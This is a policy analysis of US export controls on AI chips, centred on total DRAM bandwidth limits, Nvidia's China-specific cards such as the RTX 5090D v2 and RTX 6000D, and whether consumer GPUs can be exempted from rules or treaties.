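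Nvidia had thus already adjusted the RTX 5090D to one threshold when BIS introduced another. The card's bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s was far over the new limit, and by July 2025 Tom's Hardware listed it among the products that US export bans had stopped. Its replacement, the RTX 5090D v2, arrived in August with a narrower bus, 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists no other differences between the two cards.

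A limit on bandwidth does not reliably reduce capacity, although it did here. Each package provides 112 GB/s, so Nvidia could keep twelve at full speed and stay under 1,400 GB/s, while thirteen would have reached 1,456. Removing the other four had the side effect of cutting capacity by 8 GB. Twelve 3 GB packages would have given the card 36 GB, more than the original, at the same 1,344 GB/s. Nvidia could also have kept all sixteen packages by slowing them to 21.8 Gb/s.

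### Benchmarks of the two cards

Two Chinese review sites compared the cards. Yesky's results are in Tom's Hardware's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks*, and Expreview's are in Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance*. The percentages in the Yesky rows come from the published scores.

| Test | Tester | Performance lost by the v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four games at two resolutions, average | Yesky | 1.1% |
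| Hogwarts Legacy at 4K, the worst of these | Yesky | 2.3% |
| 3DMark Speed Way, a synthetic graphics test | Yesky | 3.4% |
| Language models (Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) | Expreview | up to 10% |
| Blender, 3D rendering, three scenes | Expreview | 10.5–19% |
| V-Ray, 3D rendering, two modes | Expreview | 7.5% and about 20% |

A 25 percent cut in bandwidth barely affected game performance, because the processor has 96 MB of cache, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. This cache can hold much of the data a game reuses, but a language model's weights are far too large to fit in it.

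A model limited entirely by bandwidth would have slowed by 25 percent. The Llama models probably slowed by less because some of their work, such as reading the prompt, depends on arithmetic speed instead. Lower bandwidth is a more likely cause of the AI losses than reduced capacity, which Khan blames, because the Llama models in this test fit easily into 24 GB. Capacity matters for larger models, such as one with 27 billion one-byte weights, which fits on the RTX 5090D but not on the v2.

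3D artists lost more in these tests than gamers or AI users did. Blender's test scenes also run on cards with 8 GB, so capacity cannot explain their losses either. Still, this is a fairly good result for a threshold that covered a consumer product. Most buyers got a card that played games about as well as the older one, at the same list price of $2,299. Chinese shops had been selling the older card for about $500 above list price, so the v2 may have been cheaper in practice. For several months, though, buyers could not legally get either version from Nvidia's usual suppliers.

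The result also depended on the RTX 5090 having more bandwidth than games could use. A 25 percent cut would probably slow games more on a card with a narrower bus, and the benchmarks are not evidence that a limit of 1,000 GB/s would have had as little effect.

Overclocking could take the v2 past the 1,400 GB/s limit. Its memory would reach that total at 29.2 Gb/s per connection, only 4 percent above the normal setting. If its packages run at 34 Gb/s, as W1zzard found on every RTX 50 card he had reviewed, the total rises to 1,632 GB/s, or 91 percent of the RTX 5090D's bandwidth. Colorful, a Chinese card maker, showed a version of the v2 built for overclocking in June 2026, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*. Wccftech had reported shortly before that China was refusing import permits for the card. Colorful denied this and said it was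 still making and selling the v2. The company has an interest in denying the report, but it would also be among the first to know if permits were being refused.

### The bandwidth of the RTX 6000D

Nvidia's second card for this limit was the RTX 6000D, the 84 GB version of the RTX PRO 6000. Its bandwidth is almost certainly 1,398 GB/s, although 1,570 GB/s has also been reported.

NVIDIA lists the memory speed of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition as 24.95 Gb/s per connection. At that speed, the RTX 6000D's 448 connections give 1,397 GB/s, which matches, within rounding, the figure in a Reuters story carried by CP24, *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). The teardown that Club386 described also points to the Server Edition, since the card had that version's fanless cooler. Club386 probably got its figure of 1,570 GB/s by scaling down the workstation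 card's 1,790 GB/s, which assumes 28 Gb/s per connection. That much bandwidth would also have exceeded the limit the RTX 6000D was designed to stay under.

The RTX 6000D's total bandwidth is about 2 GB/s, or less than 0.2 percent, below the limit. The card holds three and a half times as much memory as the RTX 5090D v2, but a limit on total bandwidth treats the two almost identically.

The limit made bandwidth more expensive for buyers who followed the rules. According to CP24, the RTX 6000D cost about $7,000 and the H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000. That is roughly $5 per GB/s for the RTX 6000D and $2.50 to $3 for the H20. Gray-market RTX 5090s, which US rules did not allow in China, had the cheapest bandwidth there, at under $2 per GB/s.

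Earlier tests of samples showed that the RTX 5090 was faster than the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D squeaks ahead of RTX 5090D in Geekbench OpenCL* reports that the RTX 6000D beat the RTX 5090D by about 2 percent in the Geekbench OpenCL benchmark. But that benchmark seems to depend little on memory, since the RTX 5090D v2 also beat the RTX 5090D in it. The sample tests are therefore better evidence for AI work.

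JPMorgan had forecast sales of 1.5 million cards in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley 2 million. In September, the week shipments began, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). It is therefore hard to tell from sales how much the US limit reduced the card's appeal.

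### Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500

A year later, the RTX PRO 5500, a card very similar to the RTX 6000D, was in great demand. Nvidia introduced it in September 2026 with 84 GB of GDDR7, 21,760 cores and a 600-watt power limit, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). The RTX 6000D had the same memory capacity but 19,968 cores and a power limit of around 400 watts.

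ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards for $35 billion, despite warnings that Nvidia could fill only 10 percent of the orders (Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*). That is about $11,700 a card, below the US list price of $17,999 in TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. A later report put Chinese orders at $70 billion and said Nvidia could fill only 1 percent of them (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*), which would be about 60,000 cards at the same price.

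Buyers often order more than they need when they expect to receive only a fraction, so these totals exaggerate real demand. But China's large technology companies clearly want the card. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes buying compliant cards and renting abroad as their two ways to get Nvidia's computing power, and both were running short by November. In 2025 the companies had been hoping for the H20 and a more powerful successor. Their alternatives had changed since then, while the compliant card's bandwidth had stayed almost the same.

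The April 2025 limit may help settle the RTX PRO 5500's uncertain bus width. A 416-bit bus at 28 Gb/s would put the card over the limit, while a 448-bit bus at 25 Gb/s would give it the same bandwidth as the RTX 6000D. The 448-bit width is more plausible if the limit still applies, but outsiders cannot check whether it does because BIS has never published it.

### Products above and below 1,400 GB/s

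Total memory bandwidth separates consumer products from AI hardware better than most measures of individual components do. The RTX 5090 and its first Chinese version are the only consumer products in this table above 1,400 GB/s.

| Product | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Reaches 1,400 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumer hardware** | | |
| RTX 5090, RTX 5090D | 1,792 | yes |
| RTX 5090D v2 | 1,344 | no |
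| RTX 5080 | 960 | no |
| Laptop with RTX 5090 Laptop | 896 | no |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 819 | no |
| PC with Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256 | no |
| **AI and professional hardware** | | |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | 1,792 | yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 1,597 | yes |
| Intel D270 | 1,536 | yes |
| RTX PRO 5500 | about 1,400 | unclear |
| RTX 6000D | 1,398 | no |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | 768 | no |
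| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 408 (two processors) | no |

Raising or lowering the limit does not improve the result much. A limit high enough to exempt the RTX 5090 (above 1,792 GB/s) would miss every AI card in the table. A limit low enough to cover the MTT S4000 (below 768 GB/s) would also cover the RTX 5080, the gaming laptop and the Mac Studio.

Intel could also easily get the D270 under 1,400 GB/s. Leaving off two of its twenty memory packages would lower its bandwidth to 1,382 GB/s. With the 24 GB packages that Intel's partners can use, the card would still hold 432 GB. It would generate tokens about 10 percent more slowly for one user, a small loss in exchange for access to the Chinese market.

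### The January 2026 definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the first published definition of total DRAM bandwidth. It defines the term as the combined bandwidth, in GB/s, between a chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is inside the processor's package or outside it. The rule gives HBM as an example of memory inside the package and GDDR as an example of memory outside it. It does not mention LPDDR, but the definition covers it because LPDDR is DRAM.

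BIS used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Under the rule, it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and a TPP below 21,000, and if the exporter meets other conditions. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X does so narrowly, with about 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of around 20,900. Nvidia's B200 and B300 exceed the bandwidth limit, at 8,000 GB/s.

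These limits are too high to affect GDDR and LPDDR products. Exceeding 6,500 GB/s with GDDR7 at 28 Gb/s would take 59 packages, each with its own connections, while the RTX 5090 has 16. The rule makes no difference to a card below the limits that already needed no license, and it does not create a new license requirement for cards like the D270. For this kind of hardware, only the definition is useful, because a later rule could combine it with a lower limit.

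According to the rule's summary, the easier review applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The RTX PRO 5500 came out eight months after the rule. If Nvidia is shipping it to China without a license, the card presumably falls below the limits that trigger a license requirement. Its core count is not enough to confirm this, since the RTX 5090D had as many cores as the RTX 5090 but a much lower TPP.

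### Counting the memory connections

The definition must account for memory that a processor reaches indirectly. For example, an accelerator can use the main processor's memory through its PCIe slot, and BIS counts that traffic once, as part of the chip's interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth excludes links to other chips in the same package, but under the rule, any DRAM traffic not counted as interconnect bandwidth must count toward total DRAM bandwidth. A designer therefore cannot keep memory out of the count by connecting it to a small helper chip in the processor's package.

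The definition also works for computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. All the memory uses the same connections, so there is little need to decide how to divide it, as there would be with a capacity limit.

Whether to measure bandwidth per chip or per card remains open. The definition applies to a chip, so two processors with 1,300 GB/s each could share a card without either reaching the 1,400 GB/s threshold. For many inference jobs, the pair would be nearly as useful as one processor with twice the bandwidth. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo already has two processors on one card, though with much lower bandwidth.

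BIS does not specify whether to count the speed at which memory runs or the speed at which it could run. The RTX 6000D has a memory bandwidth of 1,397 GB/s at its factory setting, but its memory packages are probably rated for 28 Gb/s, which would give 1,568 GB/s. A rule that counted rated speed would then cover the card. Counting the highest speed an owner could reach by overclocking would be stricter, but that speed would vary from card to card.

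Companies also export processors before they are mounted on finished cards. Colorful, for example, puts Nvidia's processor on a circuit board of its own design. Under a literal reading of the definition, a processor without memory has no DRAM bandwidth, so a limit for such cases would need to count the bandwidth that the processor's working memory controllers support. As with capacity, a buyer could increase the bandwidth of an RTX 5090D v2 by filling its four empty memory positions, unless the maker had permanently disabled the matching controllers.

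### Laboratory tests and co-packaged capacity

Before a shipment leaves the United States under the January 2026 policy, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, including its TPP, total DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the United States, and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. It can test a representative sample that it selects from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the laboratory's customers then lose access to the easier review until they find another.

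Measuring the bandwidth of a working card is easier than measuring the speed grade of a loose package. The card already has a memory controller and the maker's settings, so the laboratory does not need a special socket or an agreed error rate. It can time a program that moves large amounts of data. The measured bandwidth will be somewhat below the theoretical maximum. A card that measures 1,400 GB/s could have a theoretical bandwidth of 1,568 GB/s, so the laboratory also has to check the bus width and the memory's clock.

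A test at the factory setting does not show whether an owner could raise the card's bandwidth. To find out, the laboratory would have to try to overclock the card, replace its firmware and reactivate disabled controllers. BIS asks for confirmation of a chip's "technical capabilities and functions", which could include such attempts, but it does not describe them. A possible increase hardly matters for the H200, whose bandwidth is more than a quarter below the limit, but would matter a great deal for a card only 2 GB/s below the limit.

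The procedure suits expensive products sold in moderate numbers. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year. A similar requirement for gaming cards would involve many card makers and many models, most of which are sold far from the United States.

Exporters must also state each chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity", meaning the memory in the same package as the processor. This includes all of the H200's HBM, but it is zero for the RTX PRO 6000 and the 480 GB D270, whose memory is in separate packages on the board. Apple puts a Mac's memory in the same package as its processor, so the figure for a 512 GB Mac Studio would be 512 GB. BIS sets no limit on this figure and uses it only to describe the product, so leaving out separately packaged memory does little harm at the moment. A capacity limit based on the same definition would exempt most of the AI cards that use GDDR or LPDDR.

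BIS has not extended its use of total DRAM bandwidth to its newest threshold. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its data-center limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s have that much TPP. Two data centers with the same TPP can differ greatly in memory bandwidth, and so in how fast they can run large models.

### Loose memory for foreign chip designers

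A limit on finished products does not cover memory that has not yet been connected to a processor. A Chinese company can buy GDDR7 or LPDDR5X abroad, put it on a card with a Chinese processor and sell the card at home. Only the finished card has a total DRAM bandwidth, and that card never crosses a border. Entry 3A090.c avoids this problem for HBM by covering stacks that are not yet part of a product, but there is no equivalent entry for GDDR or LPDDR.

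The memory for a Chinese version of the D270 would look ordinary, because each of its twenty LPDDR5X packages could also go into a phone. A company planning 100,000 such cards would need 2 million packages, a tiny number in a market of more than a billion phones a year. Moore Threads and Huawei already sell accelerators with GDDR6 and LPDDR4X, so this kind of product is not new.

A government could control some of these designs by regulating the processor. If a Chinese designer has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, a rule could require a license before TSMC ships any chip whose memory controllers support more than a set DRAM bandwidth. The designer could not easily avoid the limit, because the controllers are part of the silicon. But such a rule would not affect chips made at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. For those, a government could control only the memory at the border, and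 the memory's total bandwidth depends on what the buyer builds with it.

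## Exempting consumer products by design, marketing or end use

Where consumer and AI products have overlapping specifications, a rule can distinguish them by their intended use. US controls on finished chips have done this since October 2023. They set lower limits for data-center chips than for consumer chips and include a separate procedure for the most powerful gaming cards.

### The data-center test

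The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, covered a processor only if it combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Gaming cards connect through an ordinary expansion slot, so they did not need a license. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about links. The controls then covered Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, whose computing power exceeded the limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also introduced total processing performance (TPP), after exporters complained that the older measure did not define "operations".

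To spare most other gaming cards, BIS made the limits depend on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers. The table shows how this affects exports to China. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters.

| TPP and performance density | Data-center chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | license | license, or notification if BIS agrees |
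| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | license | neither |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | license, or notification if BIS agrees | neither |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 3.2 | license, or notification if BIS agrees | neither |
| Anything lower | neither | neither |

A chip counts as a data-center chip if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. A gaming card therefore loses its exemption if its maker advertises it for servers, and a server card does not become exempt by being advertised to gamers. According to the IAPS think-tank study *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, Nvidia's driver license forbids using many of its consumer cards in data centers. That clause protects Nvidia's sales of more expensive cards, but it also helps the company show that it did not market the cheaper ones for data centers.

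An inspector cannot apply the test by examining the processor, because the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same design. Other parts of the card can be better evidence. The RTX 6000D, for example, has the fanless cooler of a server card, so Nvidia would have trouble arguing that it did not design the card for data centers. If the lower limits apply to the RTX 6000D, a TPP just under 4,800 would not have been enough to avoid a license. Nvidia has not published the card's TPP.

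IAPS advised BIS to keep the test for the time being, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not game.

### The RTX 4090 and 4090 D

*China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs*, a TechPowerUp news item by AleksandarK, describes the RTX 4090 as barred from China under the stricter limits from November 17, 2023. This slightly overstates the restriction, because notification remained possible in principle, but Nvidia stopped selling the card there and introduced a replacement, the RTX 4090 D, in late December.

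Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the RTX 4090. Halving that figure, as for the RTX 5090D, and multiplying by eight bits gives a TPP of 5,284. For the 4090 D, Nvidia switched off 11 percent of the cores and kept the same clock speed, so its TPP is also 11 percent lower.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16,384 | 14,592 |
| TPP | 5,284 | about 4,706 |
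| Performance density (609 mm² chip) | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 24 GB GDDR6X |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 1,008 |

The 4090 D's TPP is only 2 percent under the limit of 4,800, and the card also needed the consumer exemption. Its density of 7.7 is well above 5.92, so it would have required a license if Nvidia had sold it for data centers. To sell the chip to data centers with neither a license nor a notification, Nvidia would have had to bring the density below 3.2, which means a TPP under about 1,950, or 37 percent of the original card's. The exemption therefore let Nvidia avoid a much larger cut in computing power.

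Neither the TPP limit nor the exemption restricted memory, so the 4090 D should generate text for one user almost as fast as the RTX 4090 it replaced. BIS did not limit memory bandwidth until the April 2025 letters, which covered the RTX 5090D.

### Notification instead of a license

The notification procedure is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment at least 25 days ahead, and BIS either lets it go or asks for a license application. BIS presented NAC as a way to see where a small number of high-end gaming chips were going. Because BIS can still ask for a license application, NAC is less of an exemption than the name "license exception" suggests. It also suits a single large order better than a gaming card that thousands of shops sell, which may be one reason Nvidia redesigned the RTX 4090.

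A second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notification. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) explains that NAC covers exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries, while ACA covers exports to some less sensitive countries and transfers inside China. BIS is therefore notified when a card enters China but not when the importer resells it there. A company could build a stockpile by buying from many importers without being named in any of their notifications.

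IAPS proposed two fixes to the exception. BIS would deny it to companies on its list of restricted buyers and to their close partners, and would require exporters to vet their customers properly before using it. Neither change would stop someone buying through ordinary shops, but both would make large purchases slower and more visible.

### The November 2026 rule

The latest US chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its official summary lists no change to NAC or to the limits for consumer cards. The rule removes several license exceptions, but according to Morrison Foerster these belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. NAC predates that plan.

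In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor exceeds the limits and is for data centers unless someone shows otherwise. A packaging company could overcome this presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with a higher ceiling from 2027 for chips without HBM. The new rule leaves designers in countries subject to a license requirement fewer ways to overcome it. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make a large gaming processor will not be able to do so just by describing the chip as a consumer product.

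The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This could affect gamers in those countries, because the RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704 puts it in the same legal category as many AI accelerators. The summary describes an exception for companies headquartered in the US but does not mention consumers.

The part most relevant to consumer cards is the new control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 1,790 RTX 5090s. Because this control depends on end use, it covers gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more regardless of how they are marketed. It does not cover cards like the RTX 4090 D, because the consumer exemption removes them from the category. An exporter could knowingly supply them to such a data center without needing a license under this control.

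### Memory inside consumer electronics

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) differently from finished products that contain it. Loose HBM cannot be exported under license exceptions NAC or ACA, because a buyer might divert it into AI chips. A product containing HBM may use either exception if the product itself qualifies. A temporary license lets consumer products containing HBM go to any destination, unless they are on its list of advanced computing items. Items on that list must be for final use outside China and a number of other countries.

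This is more lenient than BIS's approach to processors. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused because assembling chips into larger products could then become a way around the controls. The same risk exists with HBM, but BIS considers the controls on the finished product sufficient.

A government could quite easily copy the second half of this arrangement for GDDR7 and LPDDR5X, restricting loose packages but exempting those already built into a phone or gaming laptop. The difficulty is that China assembles a large share of the world's phones, laptops and graphics cards, so the loose memory has to be shipped there first. When it ships, the seller knows the buyer, and perhaps the buyer's stated plans, but the package would work equally well in an accelerator.

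If a phone factory imports 50 million LPDDR5X packages a year under a consumer exemption and 1 percent go missing, the missing 500,000 would be enough for 25,000 cards like Intel's D270. License Exception HBM also allows a 1 percent discrepancy, which is reasonable for a few thousand expensive stacks. In a phone factory, however, breakage and faulty parts could account for a similar share, and an auditor would struggle to tell them from diversion.

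GDDR7 would be easier to track than LPDDR5X, because every Nvidia gaming card needs an Nvidia processor. A million RTX 5070s need six million packages, and Nvidia knows how many processors it has sold to each card maker. A government could compare the number of packages each card maker bought with the number needed for its processors, and ask about any surplus. A 1 percent surplus on six million packages would still be 60,000, enough for 1,875 RTX PRO 6000 cards, which use 32 each. The same comparison for LPDDR5X would need sales records from Qualcomm, MediaTek, Apple and several Chinese companies, and it would have to allow for phones with different amounts of memory.

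Signed statements from buyers are the usual alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described their main weakness in its 2023 rule, writing that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it much harder for exporters to identify purely civil transactions. A commenter on the same rule pointed out that a Chinese computer installation can be below a threshold when the supplier asks and grow past it later. The comment concerned supercomputers, but a buyer could also repurpose a warehouse of memory packages without the supplier noticing.

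The most practical end-use exemption would probably apply to named buyers. Large phone and laptop assemblers could import without a license if they accepted audits, and everyone else would need one. Most trade could continue because the large assemblers buy most of the memory. The rule would burden small manufacturers and repair shops, and it would require the independent distributors who now sell GDDR7 by the reel to know who their customers sell to.

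### The argument for leaving consumer chips out of a treaty

An international agreement would also have to either cover consumer chips or exempt them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a treaty based on a security processor built into AI chips that could prove to outsiders what each chip had been doing. They acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips and may offer better value. They still think a treaty could exempt gaming cards, provided governments make the cards less useful in large clusters and stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

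The argument for exempting gaming cards is that training a leading model takes a data center, and a state or large company that filled one with gaming cards would be likely to attract the notice of inspectors or intelligence agencies. The more of the world's supply one buyer took, the more obvious the purchase would be. Governments could also ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. Small groups could still get enough cards to run or adapt a model, but a ban on new sales would do little to stop them, because cards are already in too many homes to recall.

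Aarne and Petrie also suggest making most consumer chips resemble game consoles, which run only software that the manufacturer approves. A small tax on general-purpose chips, or on fast networking, could encourage this. In 2010 a US Air Force laboratory was able to build a supercomputer out of 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles because Sony had let owners install Linux. Sony withdrew that option the same year. PC gamers, however, expect to run whatever they like, so a locked graphics card would be much harder to sell than a locked console.

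Existing rules offer a partial model for limiting stockpiling. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, total shipments of an approved AI chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. This limits a country's total supply, but to prevent stockpiling, a treaty would also need a cap per buyer, which would require recording who buys each card, at least for large orders.

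### Gaming cards in AI clusters

The exemption looks less safe given how people already use these cards. Before GPT-5 was released, IAPS concluded that Chinese organizations were probably using US-designed gaming cards for small and medium AI jobs. Workshops had been altering the cards to fit servers, and resellers had been stockpiling them. IAPS estimated that a determined, well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards within ten years, and possibly millions. Better policy and enforcement might cut the total to about a third.

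These estimates come from simulations of future purchases, and they contradict Aarne and Petrie less sharply than they seem to. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. That would not keep China level with the leading AI companies, but it would have been enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly.

The low price of gaming cards is a stronger objection to the exemption. IAPS put the cost of a high-end gaming card at less than a tenth of a data-center processor's, and estimated that the data-center processor would train large models about three times as fast. On those figures, gaming cards provide the same training speed for less than a third of the purchase price, though electricity, space and engineering would offset part of the saving. Aarne and Petrie note that large companies ignore this advantage for legal and practical reasons,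 but a company that cannot legally buy data-center processors has less reason to ignore it.

Some practical obstacles exist only in software. Nvidia's data-center cards can read each other's memory directly, while its drivers make gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 pass data through the computer's main processor. This slows any model too large for one card. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that a start-up called Tiny Corp worked out how the driver enforced the restriction and published a modified driver without it, which anyone with an RTX 4090 could install.

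The modified driver gives data a more direct route between cards, but the data still has to cross the expansion slot, where hardware limits it to a small fraction of the speed of Nvidia's dedicated links. Nvidia also reserves direct network transfers between cards in different machines for its data-center products. A cluster of RTX 4090s therefore remains much better at running many separate copies of a medium-sized model than at training one large model. These limits may be enough for a treaty concerned mainly with training, but they would leave a large gap in one that also tried to limit inference.

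Nvidia's attempt to stop cryptocurrency miners from buying its gaming cards had a similar result. In 2021 it began limiting the cards' mining speed, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model. By the following year, miners had software that defeated the limit on nearly all the cards. A treaty that relied on software locks would have to assume that some will fail, and that affected cards already sold will stay unlocked.

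Aarne and Petrie also assume that small groups with gaming cards would not have a powerful model's weights, because secure hardware would protect the weights. Secure hardware cannot do this when the developer publishes them. Gupta and colleagues describe how Tencent published the weights of Hunyuan-Large, its largest open model at the time, in November 2024.

### Physical signs of server memory

A drafter who distrusts both marketing and end-use statements might look for a memory feature that only servers need. The module format, error correction and the temperature rating seem promising.

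Module format is the easiest feature to see. Micron's SOCAMM2 modules for AI servers have a different shape and connector from the LPDDR5X modules in laptops, so a customs officer could tell them apart without equipment. But the accelerators of most interest here have no memory modules. Nvidia and Intel solder GDDR7 and LPDDR5X packages directly to the card, as laptop makers often do. A rule on SOCAMM2 would therefore not cover the D270's memory, and importers could still assemble SOCAMM2 modules locally from loose packages.

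Error correction used to be a better sign of server memory than it is now. The memory sticks in ordinary servers carry extra chips for check data, which let the system repair a wrong bit. Most desktop sticks lack these chips, so an inspector can often tell the two apart by counting. This doesn't work for GDDR7, because the standard includes error correction inside every die, whether the package goes into a gaming card or a server. A processor can add a second layer by storing check data in ordinary memory. If it used a sixteenth of the D270's 160 GB for this, 150 GB would remain, and the packages would look the same. Nvidia's drivers offer such an option on the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

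Designers could also avoid a rule based on error correction by leaving the feature out. Inference would often still work acceptably, since one wrong bit in a model with billions of weights usually changes little. A training run lasting weeks on thousands of cards is more vulnerable, because an error can spread through later calculations or stop the job. The rule would therefore hinder training somewhat more than inference, but it would also cover workstations and home storage servers whose owners want reliable memory.

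The temperature rating is the least useful of the three. Data centers control their air temperature, so their memory can have the same rating as a desktop computer's. Memory for cars has the widest range, typically from −40 °C to 105 °C or more, so a rule on high ratings would mostly cover automotive memory. The rating also comes from testing, like a speed grade, so a maker could sell the same package with a narrower rated range without changing the silicon.

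Many phone makers save space by stacking the memory package directly on top of the processor, and packages made for this have their own pattern of solder contacts. A rule could also exempt packages with that pattern and restrict LPDDR5X packages meant for a circuit board. This would spare a large part of the phone market but not laptops, which need board-mounted packages too. An accelerator designer could get around the rule by laying out the board to match the phone pattern, which would take some engineering but no new memory.

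Finished cards have more visible signs of being designed for servers, such as a fanless cooler, a power connector at the rear, or no display outputs. These are a poor guide to a card's use after export, because workshops already modify cards. The reconditioning that IAPS describes includes changing a gaming card's shape so that it fits in a server, and a new cooler costs much less than the processor and memory underneath it.

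## Combining several parameters in one rule

Adding a second parameter to a rule can sometimes separate products that one parameter cannot. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 have the same bandwidth, but the professional card has three times the memory. A 2025 Mac Studio can have more memory than Intel's D270, but only about half the bandwidth. A rule that used both bandwidth and capacity could classify all four correctly, which a rule using only one of them could not.

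### Requiring every condition or any one

A joint rule can cover products that exceed every limit or products that exceed at least one. The first version covers fewer consumer products, but a designer can avoid it by staying under a single limit, and will pick whichever is cheapest to meet. The second version prevents this because a product must stay under every limit to avoid the rule, but it covers more consumer products.

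Under the first US chip controls, from October 2022, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and, at the time, at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 GB/s, left the computing power and memory unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. The slower links did not reduce performance for models that fit on one chip.

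BIS closed that loophole in 2023 by dropping the condition about links. An article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, had already described a test based on computing power alone as simpler, but noted that it could also cover the graphics processors in gaming PCs. The new rule did cover them, and BIS then needed the data-center test and the notification procedure to exempt most of them.

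The effect reverses when the limits define an exemption. The January 2026 policy gives easier review to chips below 6,500 GB/s *and* below a TPP of 21,000, so a chip that reaches either limit does not qualify. A drafter who copied the "and" from an exemption into a prohibition would get a much weaker rule.

Most of the US chip rule is now a list of alternatives, some of which have two conditions. A government could add a memory clause to that list without changing the rest.

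### Chips designed to comply

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) worked out which chip features the US restricts through its limits on TPP, performance density and bandwidth to other devices. They then searched many hypothetical designs for the compliant ones that run language models best. Their optimized designs were 4 percent better at processing prompts and 27 percent better at generating text than a baseline chip that the rules restrict.

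A small gain in one stage and a large gain in the other is roughly what one would expect from the wording of the rules, because they limit arithmetic directly and do not limit memory bandwidth.

The limits also raise manufacturing costs without improving security. A designer can meet the limit on performance density by making the chip larger, much as a memory maker can enlarge a package. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 needs about 720 square millimeters to stay under a density of 3.2. In the EPFL EcoCloud talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), Ning argued that existing policies make chips more expensive to manufacture for reasons like this.

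Ning and Wentzlaff also worked on *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a 784-square-millimeter chip costs $301 to make and a 520-square-millimeter chip $187. The larger chip therefore has about 50 percent more area and costs about 60 percent more. *SPAD* also simulates Nvidia's H100 running BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion weights, and varies one feature at a time to measure how much each stage depends on memory.

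| Change to the simulated H100 | Stage | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth cut from 3,350 to 2,500 GB/s | prompt processing | 8% |
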